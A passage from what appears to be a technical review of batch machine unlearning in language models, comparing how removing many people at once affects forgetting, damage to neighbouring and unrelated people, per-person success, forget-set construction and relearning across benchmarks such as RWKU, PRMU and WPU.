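That starting score for the last 50 people is close to perfect, while the same calculation gives 0.69 for the 50 people added before them. If the last 50 had as many questions as the other 100 combined, their starting score would still be about 0.87. The final third of the largest batch therefore seems to consist of people the model could already answer questions about unusually well.

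Because the batches are nested, the first 50 people are in every batch, but the people added later may differ from them. This seems to matter, because all three groups had similar scores after the batch of 150 was removed: 0.593 for targets, 0.585 for neighbours and 0.600 for unrelated people. If gradient ascent brings answers about everyone down to roughly the same level, a group that starts higher will fall further whatever the batch size.

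The balance between forgetting and damage didn't get worse with larger batches either. The neighbours' loss was 91% of the targets' loss with 50 people, 85% with 100 and 91% with 150. Most of the extra damage compared with removing one person could already be present at 50 people, or differences in who was in each batch could be hiding a trend. Chen and colleagues could check this without more training by scoring the same first 50 people in all three altered models.

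### From 10 to 20 people

Singh and colleagues doubled the number of people removed at once with JensUn from 10 to 20, keeping the model (Phi-3 Mini) and every training setting the same. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after removal. Accuracy on targets is the worst case over several wordings, and accuracy on neighbours is the average.

| | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, blanks | 91.0 → 16.3 | 92.4 → 20.4 |
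| Targets, questions | 78.6 → 6.1 | 82.5 → 16.9 |
| Neighbours, blanks | 59.6 → 40.8 | 61.2 → 39.2 |
| Neighbours, questions | 60.8 → 42.4 | 65.6 → 52.4 |

The larger batch left more knowledge of the targets in the model, especially on ordinary questions. It did more damage to knowledge of neighbours on fill-in-the-blank prompts, where accuracy fell by 22.0 points instead of 18.8, but less on questions, where it fell by 13.2 points instead of 18.4. The model's responses were as good as the original's in both cases, with win rates of 0.52 and 0.54.

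Differences in who is in each batch are a smaller problem here than in the PRMU series, because the starting scores on targets differ by less than 4 points. The 4.1-point increase on fill-in-the-blank items could be due to chance. RWKU has about 16 of these items per person, which gives the increase a standard error of between 3 and 4 points if each answer is independent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the increase on questions, which is 10.8 points with a standard error of about 3. However, answers about the same person are not independent, and a few new people who are hard to remove could produce much of the increase. If the original ten were in the larger batch and still averaged 6.1%, the other ten would need to average about 28% to account for the increase.

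Both runs were meant to make the same number of passes over each person's texts, so that each person got equal exposure. But the tuning favored the smaller batch, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the learning rate by testing three values on ten people.

In their earlier tests with 10 people, raising the learning rate from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ lowered worst-case accuracy on the targets from 16.3% to 7.8% for blanks and from 6.1% to 3.2% for questions. Accuracy on neighbours also fell, from 40.8% to 29.2% for blanks and from 42.4% to 35.2% for questions. The change on the targets' blanks was about twice as large as the change from doubling the batch. A higher rate might therefore remove 20 people as thoroughly as 10, but with some loss of accuracy on their neighbours. Developers still can't assume that settings chosen for 10 people will work equally well for 20.

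### Training passes and learning rates

Some settings also failed to carry over from one person to ten. For RWKU, Jin and colleagues removed people one at a time and searched for a learning rate for each method between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. When Singh and colleagues reused those settings for a batch of ten, some worked poorly, so they ran a new search for most methods.

Jin and colleagues used fewer passes and a lower learning rate for their own batches, which may be why NPO barely affected the targets in them. When applied to one person at a time, NPO had reduced the score on targets from 79.6 to 26.2, the lowest of any method that changed the weights.

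For gradient ascent, the confound works in the other direction. The batch runs used a lower learning rate and made two passes over each person's texts instead of three, but gradient ascent still collapsed at 30 people, whereas the single-target runs left the model's fluency almost unchanged (705.1, compared with 705.8 before). With 30 people, the model went through about 20 times as much text as in a single-target run (the equivalent of 60 passes over one person's texts, compared with three), and the lower learning rate wasn't enough to compensate.

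The same learning rate setting can mean different amounts of training. Jin and colleagues raised the rate gradually over the first 20 updates of each run. This warm-up takes up a larger share of a short run on one person than of a long run on 50, so the short run's average rate is lower.

In WPU, Liu and colleagues averaged the losses, so the batch size affected each page's share of an update as well as the number of passes. The table combines both effects, counting each page as one training example.

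| People in the batch | Passes over each page | Updates in total | Page's share of an update | Share added up over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1/20 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 1/20 | 0.1 |

The last column multiplies a page's share of an update by the number of updates that included the page. By this measure, a person in the batch of 100 received a fiftieth as much training as a person in the batch of 2. Even the batches of 2 and 20, which had the same number of passes, differ by a factor of ten. These gaps are too large to ignore, although an optimizer that rescales its updates, or gradients that point the same way for everyone, would narrow them.

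Liu and colleagues tried the same three learning rates for each method and batch size and reported the best one, so tuning effort was similar across them.

### One person against ten

Two studies of Phi-3 Mini allow another rough comparison. Jin and colleagues removed 100 people in the RWKU benchmark from the model one at a time, and Singh and colleagues removed ten people in one batch. Both scored answers about the targets with ROUGE-L recall and measured reasoning on the same problems. The starting scores were probably about 47 on both types of prompt in each study, judging by the refusal-tuned model, which had barely changed.

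| Method | People per model | Targets, blanks | Targets, questions | Change in reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1 | 22.5 | 16.9 | +0.3 |
| NPO | 10 | 22.5 | 22.3 | −4.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 25.0 | 19.1 | +2.1 |
| DPO | 10 | 22.5 | 19.6 | −6.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 17.8 | 14.3 | −0.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 40.1 | 34.6 | −3.3 |

NPO and DPO removed about as much knowledge in the batch as they did with one person at a time, except that NPO did worse on questions, but they also did more damage. Reasoning scores fell only in the batch, and scores on neighbours seem to have dropped more too. With NPO, the score on questions about neighbours fell from 61.4 to 53.6 after single-target removal and from 60.8 to 38.0 in the batch. The comparison for neighbours is less reliable, because Jin and colleagues measured word overlap and Singh and colleagues used a judge.

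In the batch, gradient ascent removed much less about the targets and still lowered the reasoning score further. These results come from the highest learning rate tested that didn't collapse the model, so a slightly higher one might have worked better.

The two studies differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues made five passes over the texts instead of three, and they may have used different learning rates. More training could explain some of the extra damage, but not why gradient ascent caused less forgetting. A lower learning rate might explain that. The ten people may also have been unusual, since a group that small can easily differ from the average of 100.

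### How the answer depends on the method

The evidence that a batch is harder than one person at a time is strongest for gradient ascent. It did worse in a batch of 10 on Phi-3, collapsed at 30 people on Llama 3 despite gentler settings, and caused less forgetting and more damage in a batch of 150 on Qwen3-VL. These tests used different models, people and scoring, and no single confound explains all three results. There is only weak evidence that removal gets even harder between 50 and 150 people.

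NPO shows a similar but less consistent pattern. In Chen and colleagues' tests on text questions, scores for targets fell by 0.180 after single-target removal and by 0.159 in the batch of 150, while the drop for unrelated people rose from 0.081 to 0.151. On text blanks, scores for targets fell by 0.099 after single-target removal and by 0.138 in the batch, but the drop for unrelated people rose from 0.007 to 0.149. The lower score on targets is hardly a success, because the model had become worse at filling in blanks about people in general.

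SGPE, Chen and colleagues' own method, applies an edit only when a prompt seems to concern a target. Removing a batch of 150 people rather than one made it more selective on text questions, but it was no longer selective on image questions. On text questions, the fall for targets grew from 0.206 after single-target removal to 0.378 in the batch, while the fall for unrelated people grew only from 0.131 to 0.158. On image questions, the fall grew from 0.170 to 0.279 for targets and from 0.045 to 0.277 for unrelated people.

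For DPO, the comparison on Phi-3 suggests that removing ten people at once does more damage for the same forgetting, but it draws on two studies that trained differently. JensUn produced less forgetting with 20 people than with 10 at the same settings, and nobody has shown whether searching for new settings would close the gap. The tests on real people don't settle the question for refusal tuning, because its batches used a lower learning rate. With invented authors, though, Yuan and colleagues found that refusals spread to other people faster as the batch grew from 2 to 20. The effect of batch size on the name-change teacher is unknown because of differences in training.

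## Damage to people who were meant to stay

When a developer removes a batch of people, the model also gets worse at answering questions about people nobody asked to remove. Some of them may be at greater risk because they are close to a target. If Stephen King is a target, Jack Nicholson is connected to him through a film and Wikipedia's links, while another American novelist may share only King's profession and country. The question "Where was Donald Trump born?" has the same form as "Where was Stephen King born?", although the answers are unrelated. A model may also have similar internal representations of two people for no reason a reader would notice.

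Researchers have studied all of these kinds of closeness, but seldom in the same experiment, and often by removing only one person at a time.

### Subjects linked on Wikipedia

Neighbours in RWKU are subjects linked from the target's Wikipedia page. The table shows their scores, out of 100, before and after Jin and colleagues removed 100 people from Llama 3 8B, one at a time.

| Method | Targets | All neighbour prompts | Neighbours, blanks | Neighbours, questions |
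|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 95.6 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
| Refusal tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 |

NPO damaged neighbours more than gradient ascent did, but it also removed more about the targets, so the two methods were about equally selective. For every point the targets lost, neighbours lost 0.31 points with gradient ascent, 0.34 with NPO and 0.94 with DPO.

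Gentler training didn't make the removals more selective. Jin and colleagues repeated them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Scores for neighbours fell only 5.4 points with gradient ascent and 4.0 with NPO, but scores for the targets fell only 18.3 and 9.9. Restricting the training to four of the model's early layers worked better, because it removed more knowledge of the targets and preserved knowledge of neighbours.

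Shared weights don't explain all the damage. In another test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and instructed the model to behave as if it had forgotten the target. The neighbours' score fell to 55.7, lower than with gradient ascent or NPO. The model seems to have applied the instruction to related subjects too.

These results don't show how much the link itself matters, because RWKU has no matching questions about unrelated people. The nearest comparison is TriviaQA, the test of general facts. With gradient ascent, the neighbours' score fell by 13% and the TriviaQA score by only 2%, from 53.5 to 52.5. With NPO, the neighbours' score fell by 20% and the TriviaQA score by 23%. The comparison is rough because the two tests are scored differently, but it suggests that removing one person with gradient ascent mostly damages related knowledge, while NPO's damage spreads further.

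Many of RWKU's neighbours are not people. King's include the films "The Shawshank Redemption", "The Green Mile" and "The Shining", so his neighbour score partly measures whether the model can still name a film's director or release date. Some target and neighbour questions are also in the wrong set. One of King's neighbour questions asks for a missing word in the title of the King novella that "The Shawshank Redemption" is based on. One of the questions used to test whether the model has forgotten King asks who wrote "Lord of the Flies", because the book influenced him. The correct answer, William Golding, counts as a failure to forget King.

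### People with the same profession or country

PRMU allows a more direct comparison because it includes questions about both similar and unrelated people. Chen and colleagues conclude that scores fall significantly more for similar people than for unrelated people, but their results for the batch of 150 on Qwen3-VL 8B don't support this. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

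| Prompt | Neighbours, gradient ascent | Unrelated, gradient ascent | Neighbours, NPO | Unrelated, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 0.167 | 0.163 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Text blanks | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Text adversarial | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Image questions | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.107 |
| Image blanks | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| Image adversarial | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
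| Average | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

With both methods, unrelated people lost slightly more on average than neighbours. Neighbours lost more in only two of the twelve comparisons, by at most 0.008.

The conclusion may fit single-target removal better. After gradient ascent on one person at a time, the model scored 0.062 lower on text questions about neighbours than on those about unrelated people. After the batch of 150 was removed, the gap was only 0.015. But part of the single-target gap may have existed before the removal. On adversarial image prompts, the score for neighbours was 0.643 both before and after, while the score for unrelated people fell from 0.747 to 0.711.

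The shared-gradient account predicts that the gap between damage to neighbours and damage to everyone else narrows in a batch. A developer who checked only neighbours after a large batch could therefore miss equally serious damage to everyone else.

Chen and colleagues also chart the damage separately for each of the five parts of their similarity score. They conclude that the damage is uneven, but they don't say which kind of similarity matters most. This would be hard to establish from the neighbours they chose. A shared profession and a shared nationality each add a full point to the score, so the five highest-scoring people will often share both with the target. The neighbours who share the target's profession are then mostly the same people who share the target's nationality. To separate the two effects, researchers would need some neighbours who share only a profession with the target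 and others who share only a nationality.

When Ma and colleagues removed single celebrities, the results also gave little sign that belonging to the same group matters much in itself, although "celebrity" is a much broader group than "American novelist".

### Questions of the same form

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared how removing entities affected several groups of questions the model was meant to keep answering. Performance dropped most on questions whose sentence structure resembled that of the material to be forgotten. They suggest that similar structure could matter more than a shared field or a connection with the target.

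Jin and colleagues' neighbour scores show a similar effect. Refusal tuning, which trains on questions, lowered the neighbours' score by 39.7 points on questions but only 8.7 on fill-in-the-blank prompts. The other three methods, which train on descriptions of the target, lowered the two scores much more evenly, by 11.7 and 11.0 points for gradient ascent, 15.4 and 19.6 for NPO, and 34.0 and 36.4 for DPO. Both types of prompt cover linked subjects, so closeness to the target is unlikely to explain why refusal tuning did so much more damage on questions.

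*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers an explanation. It separates the words of an answer into a template, which many answers share, and keywords, which carry the fact. In "Stephen King was born in Portland", the template is "was born in" and the keyword is "Portland". As unlearning proceeded, the model's loss on templates rose relative to its loss on keywords, so training suppressed the common phrasing more than the facts. The target question's gradient was also more similar to those of questions with the same form than to those of questions on the same topic. This held for gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB. Training the model not to say where King was born may therefore also make it less able to say where other people were born.

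Removing many people at once would probably strengthen this effect. If the forget set contains a birthplace question for each of 150 people, King's name appears in only one of them, but the same phrasing appears in all 150. That phrasing is a plausible source of the shared gradient component in the earlier illustration. It could also explain why unrelated people in PRMU lost as much as neighbours, since the benchmark uses similar questions for everyone.

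PRMU's results only partly fit this explanation. The training text contains question-and-answer pairs but no fill-in-the-blank prompts, and gradient ascent lowered unrelated people's scores far more on text questions than on text fill-in-the-blank prompts. But NPO lowered both scores by almost the same amount. A better test would remove the same 150 people twice, once with the same few question forms for everyone and once with varied wording, and compare the damage to unrelated people.

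### Overlapping internal representations

Removal may damage the model's knowledge of people who could not be identified from a list of links or professions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing some entities can damage seemingly unrelated ones whose internal representations overlap with theirs. This is consistent with model-editing experiments by Baser and colleagues, in which similarity between two facts' representations predicted side effects better than similarity between their gradients did.

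*Machine Unlearning under Retain–Forget Entanglement* also treats similarity in meaning and shared features learned in pretraining as separate sources of unintended damage. Its two-phase method first raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on less related examples, then limits how much it damages closely related ones.

A batch test therefore needs questions about a broad sample of other people as well as a neighbour score, and researchers need to look at individual scores as well as the average. If a model lost all its knowledge of five people out of a thousand and none of its knowledge of the rest, the average would fall by only 0.5%.

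### People close to several targets

In a batch, one person can be the neighbour of several targets. For *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 20 famous targets with ten neighbours each. Each neighbour's Wikipedia page and the target's page link to each other, and the researchers chose the neighbours with the most page views. Only 144 different people fill the 200 places on the neighbour lists. If nobody appears on more than two lists, 56 people are neighbours of two targets and 88 of one.

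Choi and colleagues removed one target at a time, so their results don't show what happens to a shared neighbour when both targets are removed together. The earlier illustration gives some idea, with a dot product of 0.04 between the gradients of unrelated people and 0.3 between a neighbour's gradient and the target's. In a batch of 20, one step of gradient ascent would raise each target's loss by 1.76η. The table shows the effect on people who were meant to stay.

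| Retained person | Rise in loss, divided by η | Damage divided by forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to every target | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Neighbour of one target | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| Neighbour of two targets | 1.32 | 0.75 |
| Neighbour of three targets | 1.58 | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, a neighbour of three targets would lose almost as much as the targets themselves. For example, if three members of a four-person band ask for removal, the fourth is a neighbour of all three.

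When targets share neighbours, the score also depends on how researchers average it. If they average the neighbour scores for each target and then average across targets, someone on three targets' lists counts three times. If they pool the neighbours and count each person once, the people most exposed to the removals carry less weight. The two averages could differ even for the same model, so researchers need to report which one they used.

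### Targets who are also neighbours

A target can also be another target's neighbour. If King and Nicholson are both in the batch but Nicholson is still on King's list of neighbours, each question about Nicholson that the model rightly fails counts as damage. Researchers can prevent this by removing everyone in the batch from the neighbour lists before calculating the score.

Neither RWKU nor PRMU makes clear whether its neighbours exclude everyone in the batch. For RWKU, Jin and colleagues told GPT-4 that a neighbour question must not involve its own target. That rule keeps King out of his own neighbour questions but allows other people in the batch. Overlap is quite likely because RWKU's targets are among the most viewed people on Wikipedia and the researchers also used popularity to narrow the list of neighbours. Chen and colleagues describe PRMU's neighbours as "non-target individuals",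 which could mean people outside the whole batch or only people other than the target in question.

The possible error depends on how selective the removal is. Suppose PRMU draws its neighbours from its own 1,080 people, and neighbours are no more likely than anyone else to be in the batch. In a batch of 150, about 14% of neighbours would also be targets (149 out of 1,079). A perfect removal would reduce the targets' score on text questions from 0.777 to 0 and leave everyone else's unchanged, but the measured neighbour score would still fall by about 0.11.

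The error would be much smaller for gradient ascent, because targets and neighbours lost nearly the same amount. Removing the overlap would change the neighbours' drop on text questions only from 0.167 to about 0.164. Failing to exclude targets would therefore make the most selective methods look worse than they are but hardly affect the least selective ones.

*GONE* (2026) starts from a knowledge graph, a network of subjects linked by relationships, and defines three sets of facts that don't overlap. The first contains the facts to forget, the second contains closely related facts to preserve, and the third contains facts more than three links away, used to test for wider damage. Each target has ten neighbours. For a batch of people, a developer would have to redraw the sets whenever someone joined the batch, because that person might already be in one of the sets meant to be kept.

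### Training on neighbours

A developer can try to protect neighbours by including data about them in the retain set used for training. Choi and colleagues used 90,954 question-and-answer pairs about their 144 neighbours and 50,000 general instructions with responses. They measured *retain quality*, a harmonic mean of six scores covering both kinds of material. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.2 out of 100. Gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal tuning lowered the score to between 0 and 3.5 without retain data, and to between 44.9 and 46.6 with both kinds.

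The researchers then left out the neighbours and trained only on the general instructions. Forgetting and general abilities were about the same as before, but retain quality was clearly worse. They suggest the model had trouble telling the two groups apart when trained only on general material. However, they split one collection of questions into training and test sets, so the test probably covered people who were also in the training data. The test doesn't show whether training on some neighbours protects others.

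Opt-Out, the method Choi and colleagues propose, combines NPO and retain training with a penalty for moving the weights too far from their original values. The penalty raised the forgetting score from 82.6 to 87.8 but left retain quality at 46.6, so the retain data seems to be what protected the people who were meant to stay.

In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training on neighbours with training on Wikipedia text. In their method, the model writes questions about subjects it associates with the target, leaving the target out. They tested it on eight people from RWKU with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. KL here means a retain loss that penalizes differences from the original model's predictions.

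| Training | Targets | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| Gradient ascent + ordinary training on Wikipedia | 0.483 | 0.564 |
| Gradient ascent + ordinary training on neighbours | 0.486 | 0.584 |
| Gradient ascent + KL on Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent + KL on neighbours | 0.541 | 0.616 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.537 | 0.638 |

Replacing Wikipedia text with questions about neighbours reduced the damage to neighbours by about 15% with either retain loss. The targets' scores were slightly higher, so a small part of the improvement may come from weaker forgetting.

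In the last row, gradient ascent alone caused about as much forgetting as gradient ascent with KL but did less damage to neighbours, even though it had no retain data. It also used a higher learning rate and more passes, so the runs don't isolate the effect of adding a retain loss. They support using neighbours rather than Wikipedia text as retain data, but they don't show that either is better than using no retain data.

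In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) took 20 little-known people from WPU and removed them from Llama 3.1 8B in one batch. Before the removal, they fine-tuned the model on all the questions in the study, including the test questions, to make sure it knew the answers. They compared three retain sets. One had 364 questions about subjects linked from the targets' pages, another had 1,144 questions about people with the same professions as the targets, and the third had equal numbers of both kinds. All three also included general questions.

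With all three objectives tested (gradient ascent with retain training, NPO and DPO), the same-profession set preserved more of the model's other knowledge than the linked set did. The difference was especially large for gradient ascent. With the linked set, the score on retained knowledge fell below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 targets, compared with an overall score of 0.73 before removal. With the same-profession set, the score on retained knowledge was as high as 0.65, and the forgetting score stayed above 0.85 for every target.

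This doesn't establish that people with the same profession make better training material than linked subjects. The same-profession set was about three times as large, and more than a third of the test questions were about other people with those professions. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend a varied retain set, but their equal mix did no better overall than either of the other two sets. With NPO and DPO, however, results for individual targets were worst with the linked set, better with the same-profession set, and best with the mix.

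How a developer pairs forget questions with retain questions also matters. Developers commonly cycle through the 98 forget questions until every retain question has a partner, so a question about the historian Benedetto Varchi may share a training step with one about another target's neighbour. Bushipaka and colleagues instead paired each target's questions with questions about that target's own neighbours. This raised the forgetting score by 12% with DPO, without reducing retained knowledge, but made little difference with NPO.

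Another common approach uses equal numbers of retain and forget questions in each pass. Four passes of this produced hardly any forgetting, and the researchers call the approach inefficient. But those passes used only 392 training pairs, compared with 7,204 for cycling through the full retain set. When the researchers ran DPO for 100 passes with equal numbers, or 9,800 pairs, the model scored 0.79 on forgetting and 0.78 on retained knowledge. The short run probably produced so little forgetting mainly because it had too little training.

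For a large batch, choosing retain questions by form may be more practical. At ten neighbours per target, a batch of 150 could need material about up to 1,500 people, while the number of common question forms grows much more slowly. Chang and Lee found that training on questions with the same structure as the forget set protected other questions of that kind, and protected the other groups of retained questions at least as well as the alternatives did. But as the gradient illustration suggests, a close neighbour of several targets would still need retain questions about that person.

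Training on questions of the same form may also bring back what the model was meant to forget. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, fine-tuning a model on such questions after the removal quickly restored the suppressed templates, and the forgotten keywords returned as well. This doesn't contradict Chang and Lee, whose result concerns training during the removal. But a developer who tried to repair damage to retained people this way would need to test every target again.

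## Whether the removal holds for every person in the batch

Each removal request concerns one person. If a model forgets 95 people out of 100, the average looks good, but the other five did not get what they asked for. Studies of batches usually report one average over all the questions about all the targets, so readers can't tell whether the removal failed for anyone.

### What an average leaves out

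Suppose removal succeeds for each person with probability 0.95, independently of everyone else. The chance that it succeeds for all n people is then 0.95ⁿ.

| People in the batch | Chance that every removal succeeds | Success rate per person needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.95% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 99.97% |

Removals probably don't succeed or fail independently, because the same weight updates affect everyone in the batch. Too little training, for example, could leave many people in the model at once. With batches of 20 people, an average success rate of 95% could mean that every run fails for exactly one person, in which case no run succeeds for the whole batch. It could also mean that 19 out of 20 runs succeed for everyone and the other succeeds for nobody, in which case 95% of runs succeed for the whole batch. Only results for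 each person from repeated runs can distinguish these cases.

The same problem arises within a single run. When Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove ten people in RWKU, worst-case accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 6.1%. RWKU has about 14 such questions per person, so the model could still answer about nine of the 144. Those nine might be spread across nine people or all be about one person. If the model had an independent 6.1% chance of answering each question, it would fail all 14 for only about 41% of people.

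### Training text that misses facts

Results are uneven partly because the training text covers some people better than others. When Ma and colleagues removed invented authors from Llama 2, the full list of facts worked better than question-and-answer pairs that the model generated itself, but how much better depended heavily on the training objective. The table shows how often the model still picked the correct answer over several altered ones, and the average probability it gave to the correct answers. Before removal, these figures were 65.5% and 0.99.

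| Objective | Correct choices, full list | Correct choices, generated pairs | Probability, full list | Probability, generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 22.5% | 43.3% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 39.5% | 44.5% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 21.3% | 42.5% | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| DPO with refusals + retain training | 51.5% | 50.8% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
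| NPO + retain training | 32.3% | 53.0% | 0.03 | 0.51 |

NPO was the most sensitive to missing facts, so in a batch it would probably produce large differences between people whose training texts covered them unequally. DPO with refusals gave similar results with either set, but mainly because it left many of the facts in the model both times.

Ma and colleagues also replaced generated pairs with pairs from the full list, a few at a time, while keeping the total at 20. Forgetting improved for most methods and utility stayed about the same, so the text's content mattered, not only its length. They measured coverage by how closely the generated pairs matched the full list in meaning, which was 0.21 for 10 pairs, 0.31 for 20, 0.37 for 30 and 0.41 for 40.

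These were single-target removals, so they don't show how much people in one batch would differ. A developer who uses the same number of questions for everyone will cover a smaller share of what the model knows about famous people. Suppose the model knows 400 facts about Stephen King and 25 about the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Twenty questions could cover 80% of the facts about Wattenbach but only 5% of those about King. The remaining facts may well survive, since Kim and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of omitted facts about a target declined little more than its knowledge of retained people.

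Li and colleagues try to uncover more of the model's knowledge of the target by building a *memory graph*, a network of things the model associates with the target. They prompt the model about the target many times and keep the names that appear in a large enough share of the answers. They then prompt it about the target together with each of those names, which produces further names. A link gets more weight the more often the two things appear together in the model's answers.

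The training questions come from random paths through the graph, which favour strong links but give less weight to names already visited. The model writes a short statement connecting each pair of neighbouring names on a path, then turns it into a question whose answer is the target. For Taylor Swift, one such question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014.

The table compares this approach with two others on the RWKU people from Li and colleagues' earlier comparison. Scores run from 0 to 1.

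| Source of the training text | Targets, gradient ascent | Neighbours, gradient ascent | Targets, NPO | Neighbours, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no removal | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| Questions the model wrote when asked directly | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.684 | 0.679 |
| RWKU's method, using outside sources | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| Memory graph | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.330 | 0.404 |

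With gradient ascent, the memory graph improved forgetting without any further loss for neighbours. With NPO it improved forgetting much more, but neighbours lost 0.286 points, compared with 0.348 for targets. Better coverage may not explain the whole improvement, because the memory graph's training text consists of questions, and the match between training and test probably helped. With gradient ascent, the memory graph did better than RWKU's text on ordinary questions (0.429 against 0.551, where lower is better) but worse on fill-in-the-blank prompts (0.637 against 0.582).

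A memory graph may also work less well for little-known people. Li and colleagues expected the graphs for TOFU's invented authors to be sparse and weakly connected, because the model had seen them in few contexts. In a batch of both well-known and little-known people, the method could therefore find plenty of material about King but very little about Wattenbach.

### Text about facts the model never knew

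For a little-known person, the forget set may instead include made-up facts. If a developer asks the model for 20 facts about Wattenbach and it has learned only five, it may make up the other 15. Kim and colleagues use the term *forget-set misalignment* for a forget set that omits facts the model has learned or includes facts it hasn't. Asking for the same amount of text about everyone could cause both problems in one batch, omitting facts about famous people and adding made-up ones about obscure people.

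The inventions harm other people. If a share u of the forget set consists of facts the model never learned, the average forget gradient is:

g = (1 − u) · g_known + u · g_unknown

In Kim and colleagues' experiment on 20 invented authors, the unknown part caused most of the damage to answers about retained people. It also lowered the final probability of correct answers about the targets, on facts left out of the forget set, from 0.624 to 0.382. Someone who looked only at the targets could mistake this drop for more thorough removal, when the model had become worse at answering questions about everyone.

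Kim and colleagues' remedy is to build the forget set from facts that the model states consistently:

1. Give the model only the target's name and ask five times what it knows.
2. Use GPT-4o to split the answers into single facts, each consisting of the person, an attribute and a value.
3. Where a value has details of its own, ask for them. If the model names a book, for example, ask when it came out, and accept "unknown" as an answer.
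4. Turn each fact into a question, sample five answers from the model, and drop the fact if the answers tend to contradict it.

In the last step, Kim and colleagues deliberately keep false statements that the model repeats consistently, because users would still see them. Someone who asks for removal may want a false statement removed just as much as a true one.

They tested the method by using gradient ascent to remove 20 TOFU authors at once, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers.

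| Forget set | Targets | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no removal | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| A language model's free recall | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU's method | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.372 | 0.621 |
| The same, without asking for details | 0.409 | 0.517 |
| The same, without the consistency check | 0.364 | 0.589 |
| The facts the model was trained on | 0.303 | 0.331 |

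Asking for details improved forgetting, and the consistency check protected retained authors. The last row complicates the explanation, because the forget set that exactly matched the model's knowledge did more damage to retained authors than any other. Gradient ascent also pushed the targets furthest in that run, so some of the differences in damage may reflect how far each run pushed them. When Kim and colleagues added training on a retain set, the exact facts did better than their method on both measures. With the exact facts, scores fell to 0.448 for targets and 0.843 for retained authors, compared with 0.521 and 0.781 with their method.

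Their method also improved forgetting for the first ten people in RWKU, with similar scores for neighbours, but they removed those people one at a time. No one has yet measured how one obscure person's invented facts affect the other people in a real batch.

### Famous and obscure people in one batch

Fame could affect removal through both of these problems and in other ways. WPU's designers expected famous people to be the hardest to remove cleanly, but an obscure person may seem easy to remove only because the model already knew little about them.

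PRMU covers people at three levels of popularity, so it is well suited to testing whether fame affects removal, but Chen and colleagues combine the levels into one score in their main results. RWKU contains only very famous people and WPU only little-known ones, so neither can test this alone. Comparing the two would mix the effect of fame with differences in models, training text and scoring.

The nested batches in PRMU give an indirect clue, because the last 50 people added to the batch of 150 seem to have started at about 0.97 on text questions, well above the other 100. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first 100, those people ended at 0.595. If they ended at the same score in the batch of 150, the last 50 must have ended at about 0.589 for the whole batch to average 0.593. The last 50 would then have fallen by 0.38, compared with 0.085 for the first 100.

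On these assumptions, the people the model knew best lost over four times as many points as everyone else but ended with almost the same score, so they would look like the most successful removals only if removals were ranked by points lost. The last 50 people are not necessarily the most famous, because a model's score also depends on which facts the questions ask about.

Chen and colleagues could settle much of this by scoring each popularity level separately in the models they already have. Each level would need a comparison group of equally popular, unrelated people, because scores for well-known people can drop further even if the removal isn't selective.

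### Whether relearning some people brings back others

A removal that works for everyone at first may not last. For example, Stephen King might withdraw his request, and the provider would then train the model on facts about him again. Or a customer might fine-tune the model on film reviews that mention several targets. Either kind of training could also restore facts about people whose requests still stand.

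The earlier gradient illustration shows how this could happen. With 150 targets, one step raises each target's loss by 6.96η, of which 6.00η comes from the part of the gradient that everyone shares. Ordinary training on ten of those people moves the weights back along the shared direction, and each step lowers the loss on each of the other 140, who don't appear in the new training text, by 0.40η. If the gradients stayed the same, 15 steps would undo 86% of the rise for those 140 people. If a retain loss had cancelled the shared part during the removal, there would be much less to undo.

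Singh and colleagues ran this kind of test on the five historical events they had removed with JensUn, retraining the model on the removed questions about two of them. Worst-case accuracy on the other three events was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, compared with 76% for all five events before removal. With 20 questions per event, about three of the 60 answers could be recovered after 200 steps and nine after 1,000, and all nine could have concerned the same event.

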